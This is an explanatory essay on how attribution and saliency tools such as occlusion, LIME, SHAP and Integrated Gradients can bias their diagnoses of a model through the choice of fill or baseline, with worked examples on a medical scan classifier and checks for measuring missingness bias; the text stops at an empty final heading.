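# How attribution and saliency tools bias their own diagnoses of a model, and how to correct for it

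## How attribution tools diagnose a model, and where their assumptions enter

Attribution tools help people find out why a machine learning model gave a particular output. They give each part of a single input, such as an image or a row of patient data, a score called an attribution, which represents how much that part contributed to the output. Attributions for an image usually appear as a heat map over the picture, known as a saliency map. The two main ways to compute the scores are to remove parts of the input and run the model again, or to calculate gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Most saliency maps use gradients. Both methods rely on assumptions, and when an assumption fails, the scores include an effect of the tool itself that looks exactly like a property of the model on the heat map.

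Suppose a classifier for medical scans gives one film a score of 0.9 for "tumour". The film does show a tumour. It also carries a small marker in one corner, and an engineer has noticed that most of the tumour films in the training data carry the same marker. She wants to know which of the two the score depends on, because the next hospital may use no markers at all. For the sake of the arithmetic, let this imaginary classifier be very simple. If $m$ and $t$ stand for how visible the marker and the tumour are, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully visible, then

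$$f(m,t) = 0.1 + 0.8 \times \min(1,\, m+t).$$

Either one alone raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, and adding the other then has no effect. The engineer cannot see this formula and has only the model and a choice of tools.

### Tools that take parts of the input away

Occlusion is the simplest. The engineer covers one part of the image, runs the model again and notes how far the score drops. Following the formulas in Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, the attribution of part $i$ is

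$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i},\, 0),$$

where $x$ is the whole input, $x_{\setminus i}$ is everything except part $i$, and 0 is the value that takes its place. An image cut into $d$ patches needs only $d$ extra runs. On the engineer's film, however, the result is odd. With the marker covered, the tumour still produces 0.9; with the tumour covered, the marker does. Both attributions are zero, and she might conclude that the model uses neither. The subtraction is correct, but occlusion never includes a run with both of them gone.

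LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, covers many parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by cutting the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The software then draws random masks. A mask $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros, one digit per patch, and wherever the digit is 0 the software greys the patch out. It runs the model on each masked image $z$ and gives the result a weight according to how close $z$ is to the original:

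$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right).$$

Here $D$ is a distance between images and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally it fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one near this input. The surrogate is linear, $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$, and the software picks the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

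usually with a cap on how many patches may have a coefficient other than zero. The coefficients $w_i$ are the attributions.

With only a marker and a tumour, there are four possible masks. If all four have equal weight and there is no cap, the fit gives coefficients of 0.4 to both the marker and the tumour. If $\sigma$ is small, the mask that removes both parts gets almost no weight because it is so far from the original, and both coefficients approach zero, which is the occlusion result. The choice of $\sigma$, a setting of the tool, therefore determines whether the engineer sees two important features or none.

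SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows its summary from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To pay one employee fairly, calculate how much profit rises when she joins a group that is already there, and average this over all possible groups. For a model the employees are the features, and the profit is a value function $v(S)$, the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $D$ for the set of all $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

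$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the fraction as the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ if the features arrive in random order. On the film, let "absent" mean a visibility of 0. The marker raises the score by 0.8 when it arrives first and adds nothing when it arrives after the tumour, so its average contribution is 0.4. The tumour also gets 0.4. The two values add up to 0.8, because Shapley values always sum to the difference between the score with everything present and the score with nothing present.

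Calculating Shapley values exactly requires $v(S)$ for every subset, which for 20 patches means about a million values, so general-purpose software works from a sample. KernelSHAP, introduced with SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), samples masks and fits a weighted linear model to the results. LIME has the same form, but KernelSHAP's weights come from a theorem, and with them the coefficients recover the Shapley values.

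Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties they regard as desirable. This result has done a lot for SHAP's reputation, but it holds only for a given $v$ and does not help the user choose one. As Chen and colleagues point out, a machine learning model becomes a game only when the user decides what the absence of a feature means.

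### The three choices behind a removal-based tool

Covert and colleagues found that 26 published methods, including the three above, differ only in how they remove features, which model output they track, and how they summarize the results. These three choices are independent, so any way of removing features can go with any summary. This helps someone debugging a model, who can change one choice while keeping the others fixed.

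| Tool | Removal | Output tracked | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set the part to zero | Score for one class | Drop when this part alone goes |
| LIME (images) | Put in a default fill, such as grey | Score for one class | Coefficient in a weighted linear surrogate |
| KernelSHAP | Average over values taken from other inputs | Score for one class | Shapley value |

Removal is where the most obvious assumption enters. Most models cannot accept an input with a part missing. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, and, as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, note, nobody can leave a hole in that grid for the network to ignore. Something has to go into the gap. This substitute is the fill, and the assumption is that the fill means nothing to the model. A black square on a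 scan is a dark shape with sharp edges. If the training scans contained no such shapes, the masked scan is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in training, and no data ever constrained what the model does with it. The drop in the score then has two causes, the loss of the marker and the arrival of the square, and the tool reports only their sum. Jain and colleagues call the part that comes from the method of removal missingness bias. (Lundberg and Lee use "missingness" for something else, the requirement that a feature absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero.)

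Tabular data have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a column for gender, where removing the feature means setting the column to zero. Because zero also stands for one of the genders, the attribution depends on how the column is coded. If 0 stands for male, the attribution of gender for a male subject is 0. If the column is recoded so that 1 stands for male, and the model is adjusted to make identical predictions, the attribution for the same man becomes −10.

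KernelSHAP fills in missing features by averaging over values from other inputs instead of using a single fixed value. It draws these values without regard to the remaining features, which assumes that the missing and remaining features are independent. When they are not, the user has to choose between conditional and interventional SHAP, which define a missing feature differently.

Before an attribution tool can score the parts of an input, somebody has to decide what counts as a part. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, LIME cannot reveal the reason by switching patches on and off. Likewise, if the scan classifier responds to the overall brightness of one hospital's scanner, a map made of patches cannot show it.

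The choice of output receives less attention, although it can change the ranking of the features. Choosing an output to track means assuming that it is the one the user cares about. A classifier computes a logit, a raw score for each class, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the classifier has two classes and its log-odds, the difference between the two logits, falls by 2 when the marker is removed. If it falls from 6 to 4, the probability of a tumour drops by less than 0.02, but if it falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops by 0.46. A map based on probabilities would show a faint marker on the first film and a bright one on the second, although the evidence lost is the same. Some tools instead track the loss, which measures the model's error against the true label. If the marker causes the model to wrongly call a healthy film a tumour, it raises the tumour score but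 makes the prediction worse. Its attribution is then positive if the tool tracks the score, and negative if the tool credits features for reducing the loss.

Every method has to summarise the outputs for up to $2^d$ combinations of features in $d$ scores, which loses information about interactions. Covert and colleagues count it as a weakness of occlusion that it neglects interactions, which the Shapley value accounts for. But Shapley values can still hide an interaction. A second classifier that gives 0.9 only when the marker and the tumour are both present, and 0.1 otherwise, has Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.4, the same as the classifier in which either is enough. Occlusion separates the two models, giving zeros for the first and 0.8 for each feature in the second. The difference matters to the engineer because the first model will call a tumour on a healthy film that carries the marker,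 while the second will miss a tumour on a film that lacks it.

### Tools that follow gradients

A gradient tool covers nothing up. It computes

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. For a neural network, one backward pass through the layers gives this number for every pixel, so the method is fast. The reasoning behind it comes from linear models, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe the gradient as the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network.

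The analogy to a linear model assumes that the slope is the same everywhere, which is not true of a deep network. The gradient describes the function at one point, but the engineer wants to know the effect of a much larger change, from a film with a marker to a film without one. On her film, $m + t$ is 2, well past the level at which the score stops rising, so both gradients are zero. This failure is known as saturation.

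Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid this. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a whole reference input that stands for "no features"; for images they suggest a black picture. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

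For the film, the path runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The gradient for each feature is 0.8 over the first half and zero over the second, so each feature gets 0.4. The attributions again add up to 0.8, the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum over steps along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and they advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the right total and to use more steps if they do not.

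This is a good habit, but it only catches a poor approximation of the integral. The total comes out right for any baseline, even a bad one, and the choice of baseline is the main assumption in Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for any pixel that is black in the scan, so its attribution is zero whatever the model does with that pixel. A dark lesion can therefore disappear from the map. The path from the baseline to the scan also matters, because every point on it is a dimmed copy of the scan, and the model may never have seen scans that dark.

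Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms, formal properties that they thought any attribution should have, and claimed that the axioms single it out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four new sets of axioms, each of which does single out Integrated Gradients within a certain class of methods. This debate matters little to the engineer, because she has to choose a baseline whichever axioms she accepts.

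### Tool bias, sampling noise and mismatched questions

When a map looks wrong, people tend to call the tool "unreliable", a word that covers several faults needing different remedies.

Tool bias is a systematic error introduced by the tool's own procedure. If black squares push the classifier towards "tumour", occlusion will understate the importance of every patch on the film every time it runs. More computing time does not help, because the error is not random. Missingness bias is one example. Another is the failure of methods that use a black baseline to detect the importance of black pixels.

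Sampling noise is the variation between runs on the same input with the same settings. It arises in LIME and sampled versions of SHAP because each run draws different masks. Sarpong and Commey state that the variance of Shapley values estimated from random orderings is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, so using four times as many halves the typical error. Occlusion with a fixed fill, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline have no sampling noise. Their results repeat exactly if the model is deterministic, but they can still be biased.

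A mismatched question can mislead the user even when the tool makes no error. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives the first feature nothing and the second feature everything. Both results are correct. Suppose $x_1$ is the marker and $x_2$ is the tumour. The baseline $(0,0)$ is a film with neither, so both share the credit for the rise in the score. The baseline $(1,0)$ is a healthy patient's film with the same marker, so only the tumour is new. An engineer who worries about the marker and uses the second baseline will get a reassuring map, but it doesn't address her worry, because a marker present in both films gets no credit whether or not the model relies on it.

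All three faults lie in the tool or in its use. They are distinct from bias in the model, which the tools are meant to find. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity partly by the word "Posting", which has no connection with either subject. In the training data, 99 per cent of the messages with that word belonged to the atheism class. "Posting" was a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not where people will use the model, and LIME correctly gave it weight. Likewise, if the scan classifier depends on the marker, a map that highlights the marker is correct.

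A marker can also look bright because of the fill, and the resulting map may look identical to one produced by the model's reliance on the marker. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could think of no empirical test that would distinguish the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method, so they turned to axioms and concluded that these rule out artefacts of the method. That conclusion seems too strong. In the same paper they warn that a badly constructed baseline can leave its own traces in the attributions, and Integrated Gradients satisfies their axioms whatever the baseline.

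Sampling noise is the easiest fault to isolate, because the engineer can repeat the run with a new random seed and compare the results. Tool bias and a mismatched question are harder to separate, because changing the fill affects both. If she replaces the black square over the tumour with healthy tissue, the masked film is probably closer to the training data, which should reduce the bias. But she is also now comparing the original film with that of a healthy patient, rather than with one that has a black square. If the scores change, she can't tell from that alone whether the reduced bias or the new comparison caused it.

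## Measuring what the removal step itself does to the model

The engineer can make more progress by setting attribution aside for now and measuring how the classifier responds to the fill. The formula for a removal-based score shows what she has to measure.

### How the fill gets into the score

Suppose the logit for "tumour" is a plain sum over patches. Each patch $i$ adds $a_i$ while it is present. When the tool removes the patch, the fill that takes its place subtracts $b_i$. With $z_i = 1$ for a patch that is present, $z_i = 0$ for a filled one, and $c$ for a constant, the logit is

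$$f(z) = c + \sum_i \bigl[a_i z_i - b_i(1 - z_i)\bigr] = \Bigl(c - \sum_i b_i\Bigr) + \sum_i (a_i + b_i)\, z_i.$$

The right-hand side is linear in the mask, so LIME's surrogate can fit it exactly. With enough masks, however it weights them, LIME therefore returns $a_i + b_i$ as the attribution of patch $i$, not the $a_i$ the engineer wants. Occlusion and Shapley values give the same result, because filling patch $i$ lowers the logit by $a_i + b_i$ regardless of which other patches are present.

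The numbers in this example are invented:

| Patch | What the patch adds, $a_i$ | What the fill subtracts, $b_i$ | Attribution, $a_i + b_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Tissue beside it | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Empty corner | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The empty corner ranks first, although it contributes nothing to the logit. Perhaps the corner is pale and the tissue around the tumour is dark, so a black square stands out more in the corner. The ranking is wrong because the fill's own effect, $b_i$, differs from patch to patch. If the fill subtracted 2.2 everywhere, the attributions would be 4.2, 2.7 and 2.2, all too large but in the right order.

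More masks cannot separate $a_i$ from $b_i$, but a second fill helps a little. If the corner's attribution is 2.2 with a black fill and 0.2 with a grey one, the engineer learns that the effects of the two fills differ by 2.0 there. She still does not know whether the remaining 0.2 comes from removing the corner's original content or from adding the grey.

A published result has the same form. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, studied LIME on a model that multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a weight $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results. They proved that, with many samples, the coefficient of patch $J$ approaches

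$$\sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u),$$

where $\bar{x}_u$ is the value of the fill at pixel $u$. The part with $x_u$ is $a_i$, and the part with $\bar{x}_u$, including its minus sign, is $b_i$.

Their formula also shows that LIME can miss an important patch, just as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline misses black pixels. The coefficient is close to zero whenever the patch is already nearly the same colour as the fill. LIME's image software is prone to this because, according to Garreau and Mardaoui, it fills each superpixel with that superpixel's own mean colour by default. If the marker on the engineer's film is a plain white rectangle and forms one superpixel, LIME will replace white with white and give the marker an attribution of zero, however much the model depends on it.

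In real networks, the effect of filling one patch can depend on which others the tool has filled. This matters for LIME because it fills so many at once. By default it fills each patch with a probability of one half, so with 100 patches, about 95 per cent of the masks fill between 40 and 60 of them. LIME gives more weight to images closer to the original, but this does little to reduce the influence of heavily filled ones. Under the default settings that Garreau and Mardaoui list, an image with half its patches filled still has about half the weight of the untouched image. LIME's explanation of a model therefore comes largely from images with about half their patches filled.

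### What half-filled images do to an image classifier

Jain and colleagues, who named missingness bias, measured how a classifier behaves on images with parts blacked out. They tested a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 10,000 validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They divided each image into a grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels square, and blacked out more and more of them, first in random order, then starting with the most salient, then with the least salient.

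On complete images, the network spread its predictions about evenly over the classes. When the researchers blacked out a random half of the patches, the predictions concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares resembles. The network classified one image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones, judged by how close the two labels are in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning.

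Predictions also flipped quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first, which is hard to explain by lost information. But they ranked the patches with a saliency map from a standard ResNet-50, so "least salient" means unimportant according to another attribution tool, which may be wrong.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) supply stronger evidence in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They also blacked out patches for a ResNet-50 and found that removing random patches reduced its accuracy faster than removing the most salient ones first. If lost information were the main cause, removing the salient patches first should have reduced accuracy faster. Their explanation is that salient patches tend to be adjacent and leave one large hole, while random patches leave a scattered, maze-like pattern.

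The shape of the hole can also help the model. If someone cuts out a dog along its outline, the hole is shaped like a dog, and Balasubramanian and Feizi show that such outlines can reveal the class. The score then falls too little, and the analyst concludes that the model hardly used the dog. This effect is a negative $b_i$ in the sum above.

Fills other than black also cause bias. Jain and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their tests with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the patches caused less bias, but it left enough information that a person could often still guess the class of a fully blurred picture. The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks and at every patch size from 14 to 56 pixels, though it was weaker for very large patches.

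### What happens to the explanations

To test whether the bias affects the attributions, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 masks per image and eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of top-ranked patches by dividing the number of patches in both lists by the number in either. The ResNet-50's lists agreed hardly better than random ones. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which gives a score of roughly 0.05.

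Not all of this disagreement is bias. Pure magenta is a harsher fill than most people would choose, and changing the fill colour changes what the image is compared with. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, since LIME estimated 196 coefficients from only 1,000 random masks. Even so, a user who sees one of these maps has no reason to expect a similar map from a different fill colour.

The second experiment used the top-k ablation test, which blacks out the $k$ highest-ranked patches and counts how many predictions change. A good explanation should change them quickly. Jain and colleagues compared four rankings on the ResNet-50:

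- LIME's ranking for that same network
- LIME's ranking for a second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start
- LIME's ranking for a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a set of patches
- a random ranking

All four changed the predictions at about the same rate. The test blacks out patches too, and the black squares may have flipped the predictions whichever patches they covered. A good ranking and a useless one would then get the same result, so the experiment does not show that LIME's rankings were no better than chance. Every deletion score that relies on the same kind of fill has this problem.

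### Evidence from later models

Jain and colleagues trained these old networks with only random cropping and flipping, whereas many later training recipes also cover parts of the images. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches lost far less accuracy when they masked its input. The size of the bias in one ResNet-50 is therefore a poor guide to its size in another, let alone in a different kind of network.

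The effect also depends on architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out image patches, a vision transformer was affected much less than the ResNet-50. Replacing convolutional networks with transformers may not eliminate the problem, however. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a vision transformer on brain scans and blacked out parts of the scans. The predictions drifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still clearly visible, and the drift persisted when they spared the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

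Their other tests covered chest X-rays, microscope images of breast tissue, medical exam questions for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and tables of patient data for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They replaced words in the text with a made-up string and values in the tables with column averages. They report missingness bias in images, text and tables.

None of these models is among the strongest of 2026, but hospital classifiers rarely are either. Sridhar and colleagues say nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the architecture and the variety of the training data. The engineer therefore has to measure the bias in her own classifier.

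### Putting a number on the shift

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on ablated inputs and on clean ones. Let $p_k$ be the share of clean inputs that the model puts in class $k$, and $q_k$ the share of ablated inputs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to express how far one distribution lies from another:

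$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

If the scan classifier splits the clean films 50/50 between "healthy" and "tumour" and the ablated films 90/10, the result is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A value of zero means the frequencies have not changed. Starting from an even split between two classes, the maximum is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, reached when every ablated film is assigned to the same class.

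The order of the two distributions matters. If the model predicts a class on ablated inputs that it never predicts on clean ones, $p_k$ is zero and the result is infinite. This will happen often with many classes and few images. Adding a small constant to every count prevents it.

Sridhar and colleagues trace the measure to the two earlier studies, but those reported the entropy of the predicted classes, which is slightly different. Entropy is high when a model spreads its predictions evenly across classes and low when most of them fall in a few. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over $K$ classes, the KL divergence equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy on ablated inputs, so on ImageNet the two measures are nearly equivalent.

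Changes in entropy and KL divergence can differ sharply on unbalanced data. Suppose a screening classifier labels 90 per cent of clean films as healthy but, after filling, labels 90 per cent of them as tumours. The entropy is the same before and after, but the KL divergence is 1.76.

### What the KL measure misses

Prediction changes in opposite directions cancel out in the KL divergence. Suppose the model predicts a tumour in 50 of 100 films. If the fill turns 20 tumour predictions into healthy ones and 20 healthy predictions into tumours, the split is still 50/50 and the KL divergence is zero, although 40 per cent of the predictions have changed. The engineer should also count how many predictions flip, as Balasubramanian and Feizi do by reporting the share of unchanged predictions next to the entropy.

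The measure also counts changes in prediction that a good model should make. Once the tool has removed the tumour from a film, "healthy" is a sensible answer. Suppose a faultless classifier labels films divided into 16 patches, and half the films have a tumour, which is confined to one patch. If the tool has a 50 per cent chance of filling each patch, the tumour disappears from half of the tumour films, and the share of tumour predictions falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The KL divergence is then 0.13, even though the classifier has no bias. If the tool instead fills 15 of the 16 patches, chosen at random, the divergence rises to 0.55.

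Sridhar and colleagues find that the bias varies with the share of the input removed. In a medical dataset, some of that variation may be a correct response to missing evidence. This objection doesn't apply to their examples where the tumour remains visible, but it does apply to the KL figure, which averages over random masks, including those that cover the tumour. The ImageNet results are less open to the objection, because missing evidence doesn't justify classifying a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword.

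A third problem is that the formula counts only the top class, while LIME and its relatives work with logits or probabilities. The KL divergence can therefore warn of a problem, but it does not measure how wrong a particular map is. Suppose the log-odds of a tumour on some film is 6, and black fill in the empty corner lowers it by 2.2, as in the invented example. The prediction stays "tumour", so the KL divergence does not change, yet occlusion ranks the corner above the tumour. Conversely, a fill that lowers the log-odds by the same amount in every patch may flip most of the predictions and leave the ranking intact.

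### Three fills in audio

In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) looked at the model's whole output instead of its top class. They studied audio classifiers, which usually take a sound as a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and pitch on the other. They used 1,100 clips, 50 from each of 22 classes, including dogs, rain and bagpipes. They compared three ways to fill the removed parts of the spectrogram: zero removes all sound, mean holds each frequency at its average loudness for the clip, and noise inserts random values scaled to that average.

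The three classifiers were AST, a transformer, and two versions of PANNs, a family of convolutional networks. AST had been trained with SpecAugment, a procedure that sets random time spans and frequency bands to zero. The two PANNs versions differed only in whether their training had used it.

The researchers first filled the entire clip, intending to remove all of the original. The table shows the class that the classifier most often ranked first, with its average confidence from 0 to 1.

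| Classifier | Zero | Mean | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST, with SpecAugment | Silence, 0.61 | Mains hum, 0.69 | White noise, 0.47 |
| PANNs, without SpecAugment | Silence, 0.33 | Buzzer, 0.22 | White noise, 0.34 |
| PANNs, with SpecAugment | Music, 0.19 | Sine wave, 0.51 | Static, 0.23 |

Most of these answers are reasonable descriptions of the fill. An unchanging sound does resemble a hum, and AST labeled the mean fill "mains hum" for 857 of the 1,100 clips. This is why none of the fills can represent the absence of sound. More oddly, the version of PANNs trained with zeros throughout ranked "music" first for complete silence, though with low confidence.

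García-Peguinho and colleagues say that a fill without information would leave every class at a confidence of 0.5. This seems too strict, because a classifier with no information about a clip should fall back on how common each class is, and most of the 527 classes are rare. But by either standard, a confidence of 0.69 in mains hum is far from what an uninformative fill should produce.

They then filled part of each clip, with 9,600 different masks per clip, and followed the logits of all 527 classes. Let $v_0$ be the list of logits for the completely filled clip, $v_1$ the list for the original, and $v$ the list for a partly filled one. The line from $v_0$ to $v_1$ is the axis. How far $v$ has moved along it, and how far away from it, are given by

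$$\tau = \frac{(v - v_0)\cdot(v_1 - v_0)}{\lVert v_1 - v_0 \rVert^2}, \qquad d_\perp = \bigl\lVert (v - v_0) - \tau\,(v_1 - v_0) \bigr\rVert.$$

A linear surrogate fits well if $\tau$ is close to the share of the clip that remains. A two-class example with invented logits shows what $d_\perp$ adds. The logits for "dog" and "white noise" are $(0,0)$ for the filled clip and $(4,0)$ for the original. If a half-filled clip gives $(2,2)$, then $\tau$ is 0.5, which is ideal, but $d_\perp$ is 2 because the clip now also sounds like noise. The total movement is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83, so the off-axis share is 0.71. LIME and KernelSHAP would record the rise in the "dog" logit but not the rise in the "white noise" logit.

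The average off-axis share was 41 to 53 per cent for AST and 67 to 77 per cent for the two versions of PANNs. The off-axis and on-axis shares are ratios of perpendicular lengths, so they do not add up to 100 per cent. In the invented example, each is 71 per cent.

The figures do not measure the amount of bias, for two reasons. First, a fragment of a dog's bark may sound like another animal whatever fills the rest of the clip, and this also moves the output off the axis. Second, movement in other classes does not always distort the attribution for "dog". If the tool tracks the logit for "dog", a rise in "white noise" does not affect the score. It does affect the score if the tool tracks probabilities that must sum to one, because a gain for one class is then a loss for the others.

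Comparing the two versions of PANNs gives better evidence that the fill causes part of the movement. Training with zeros greatly reduced the off-axis movement under zero fill when most of the clip was missing, but hardly changed it under mean or noise fill. If lost information were the only cause, the benefit should have extended to the other fills. In the version without this training, zero fill also pushed the output in much the same direction whether the researchers removed a little of the clip or a lot.

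When clips were 97.5 per cent noise fill, AST's score for the correct class was about halfway between its scores for the completely filled clip and the original. When less than a quarter of the clip was filled, the score was higher than for the original. A linear surrogate cannot represent either pattern.

The choice of tool affects how much of this enters the attributions. Both versions of PANNs moved furthest from the axis when fill and sound were about evenly mixed, and KernelSHAP gives such masks little weight. AST moved less as more of the original sound remained, which favours LIME because it gives more weight to masks closer to the original.

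### Checks to run before reading a map

The engineer can check her classifier with a few hundred films and no access to its inner workings.

She should begin by running the model on a completely filled film, once for each fill. If an all-black film scores 0.9 for "tumour", the model treats black as evidence of a tumour, and every attribution made with black fill is suspect. A score close to the share of tumours in the training data is more reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the fill is neutral. In the sum at the start of this section, the score for a completely filled film depends only on the total of the $b_i$, and large positive and negative values can cancel.

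Next, she masks random patches at the rates her tool will use, which are one patch at a time for occlusion and about half the patches for LIME. She should also test a few rates on either side, because the bias can change a lot between rates. With 200 films, four rates and ten masks per film at each rate, this takes 8,000 runs, the same number as eight LIME explanations at the default setting.

From these runs she can count the class frequencies and calculate the KL divergence at each rate. She should also tabulate which class turned into which, because opposite flips cancel out in the class frequencies. The class that gains most is often a clue to what the fill looks like to the model, as "crossword" was for the ResNet-50. If she has outlines of the tumours, she should repeat the count using only masks that leave them uncovered, so that any drift towards "healthy" cannot come from the loss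 of the tumour.

The most informative check is to fill regions known to be irrelevant. Jain and colleagues did something similar with 21,634 photographs that contained people. They blacked out the people for a ResNet-50, dropped the patches covering them from a vision transformer's input, and checked whether each model still found the same other objects. The ResNet-50's list of objects changed more often. Some changes may have been legitimate, since a person on a slope makes skis more likely, but the same people were removed for both models, so this probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

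The engineer faces a similar difficulty, because a region that is irrelevant to a doctor may still affect the model's output, as she suspects the marker does. An empty area of the film is a safer place to test. If she puts a grey square on plain black background, she adds something and removes almost nothing, so $a_i$ is close to zero and the change in the logit estimates $b_i$. She should try several places. If the logit changes wherever she puts the square, the model is reacting to the square. If it changes in only one corner, the model may be using that corner, perhaps because an empty corner means the film has no marker.

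With 200 films and a flip rate of around 20 per cent, her estimate will be accurate to within about six percentage points. If that many predictions flip when she covers empty background, she needs a different fill, or a model that can handle missing patches, before she can learn anything from a map of the marker.

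## Choosing what to put in place of a removed feature

If the classifier reacts strongly to black squares, the engineer can try another fill. A new fill also changes what the original image is compared with, so she has to consider both how much the fill disturbs the model and whether she cares about that comparison.

### Flat colours, averages, noise and blur

If the engineer fills the removed region with a constant colour, they compare the original film with one that has a flat patch. This makes sense where such patches already occur in the data, like the black borders on many scans. Elsewhere, the patch itself can affect the model's output. The tool also misses any part of the film that already has the fill colour.

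Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, nevertheless defend black as the natural reference for images. They compare it to the stationary road against which people measure a car's speed. They acknowledge that DETR, an object-detection model, still outputs boxes and class scores for an entirely black image, but they treat those outputs as the starting point and explain only the difference from them. This is consistent, but the result may not be much use. If a model scores an all-black film 0.7 for "tumour" and the film being explained 0.9, a map with a black baseline explains only the rise from 0.7 to 0.9. A baseline of zero also may not be black, because much image software subtracts the average colour before the image reaches the model, and zero then means the average colour.

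Replacing a feature with its dataset mean compares the input with an average case. For example, replacing a patient's blood pressure with the average shows how much the reading's difference from the average matters. The mean works less well for a column that contains only zeros and ones, because a value of 0.3 describes no patient. In images, the mean is usually just another flat colour. Microscope slides of tissue are so large that one network first turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a second network classifies the slide from the lists. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) report that the mean list tends to resemble the more common class, and that a list of zeros may carry an unintended meaning.

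Random noise has no single colour that could match the patch it replaces, but it has a strong texture, and the audio classifiers in the last section labelled it as white noise or static. It also differs from run to run, so even occlusion scores vary, and the engineer has to average over several fills. Shuffling the pixels within a patch is gentler. It keeps the colours but destroys their arrangement, so it can test whether the model uses shape or only colour.

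Blur compares the film with an out-of-focus copy of itself. It is a reasonable choice for testing whether the model depends on fine detail, such as the texture of a tumour's edge, but a poor one for testing large, smooth features. Blurring a big white marker softens its outline but leaves a white area in the corner, so the score barely falls even if the model depends on the marker.

People tend to choose these fills because they look empty to a human. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) fed images made entirely of fill to a version of ResNet-50, which confidently predicted a class for most of the fills.

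### Baselines for Integrated Gradients

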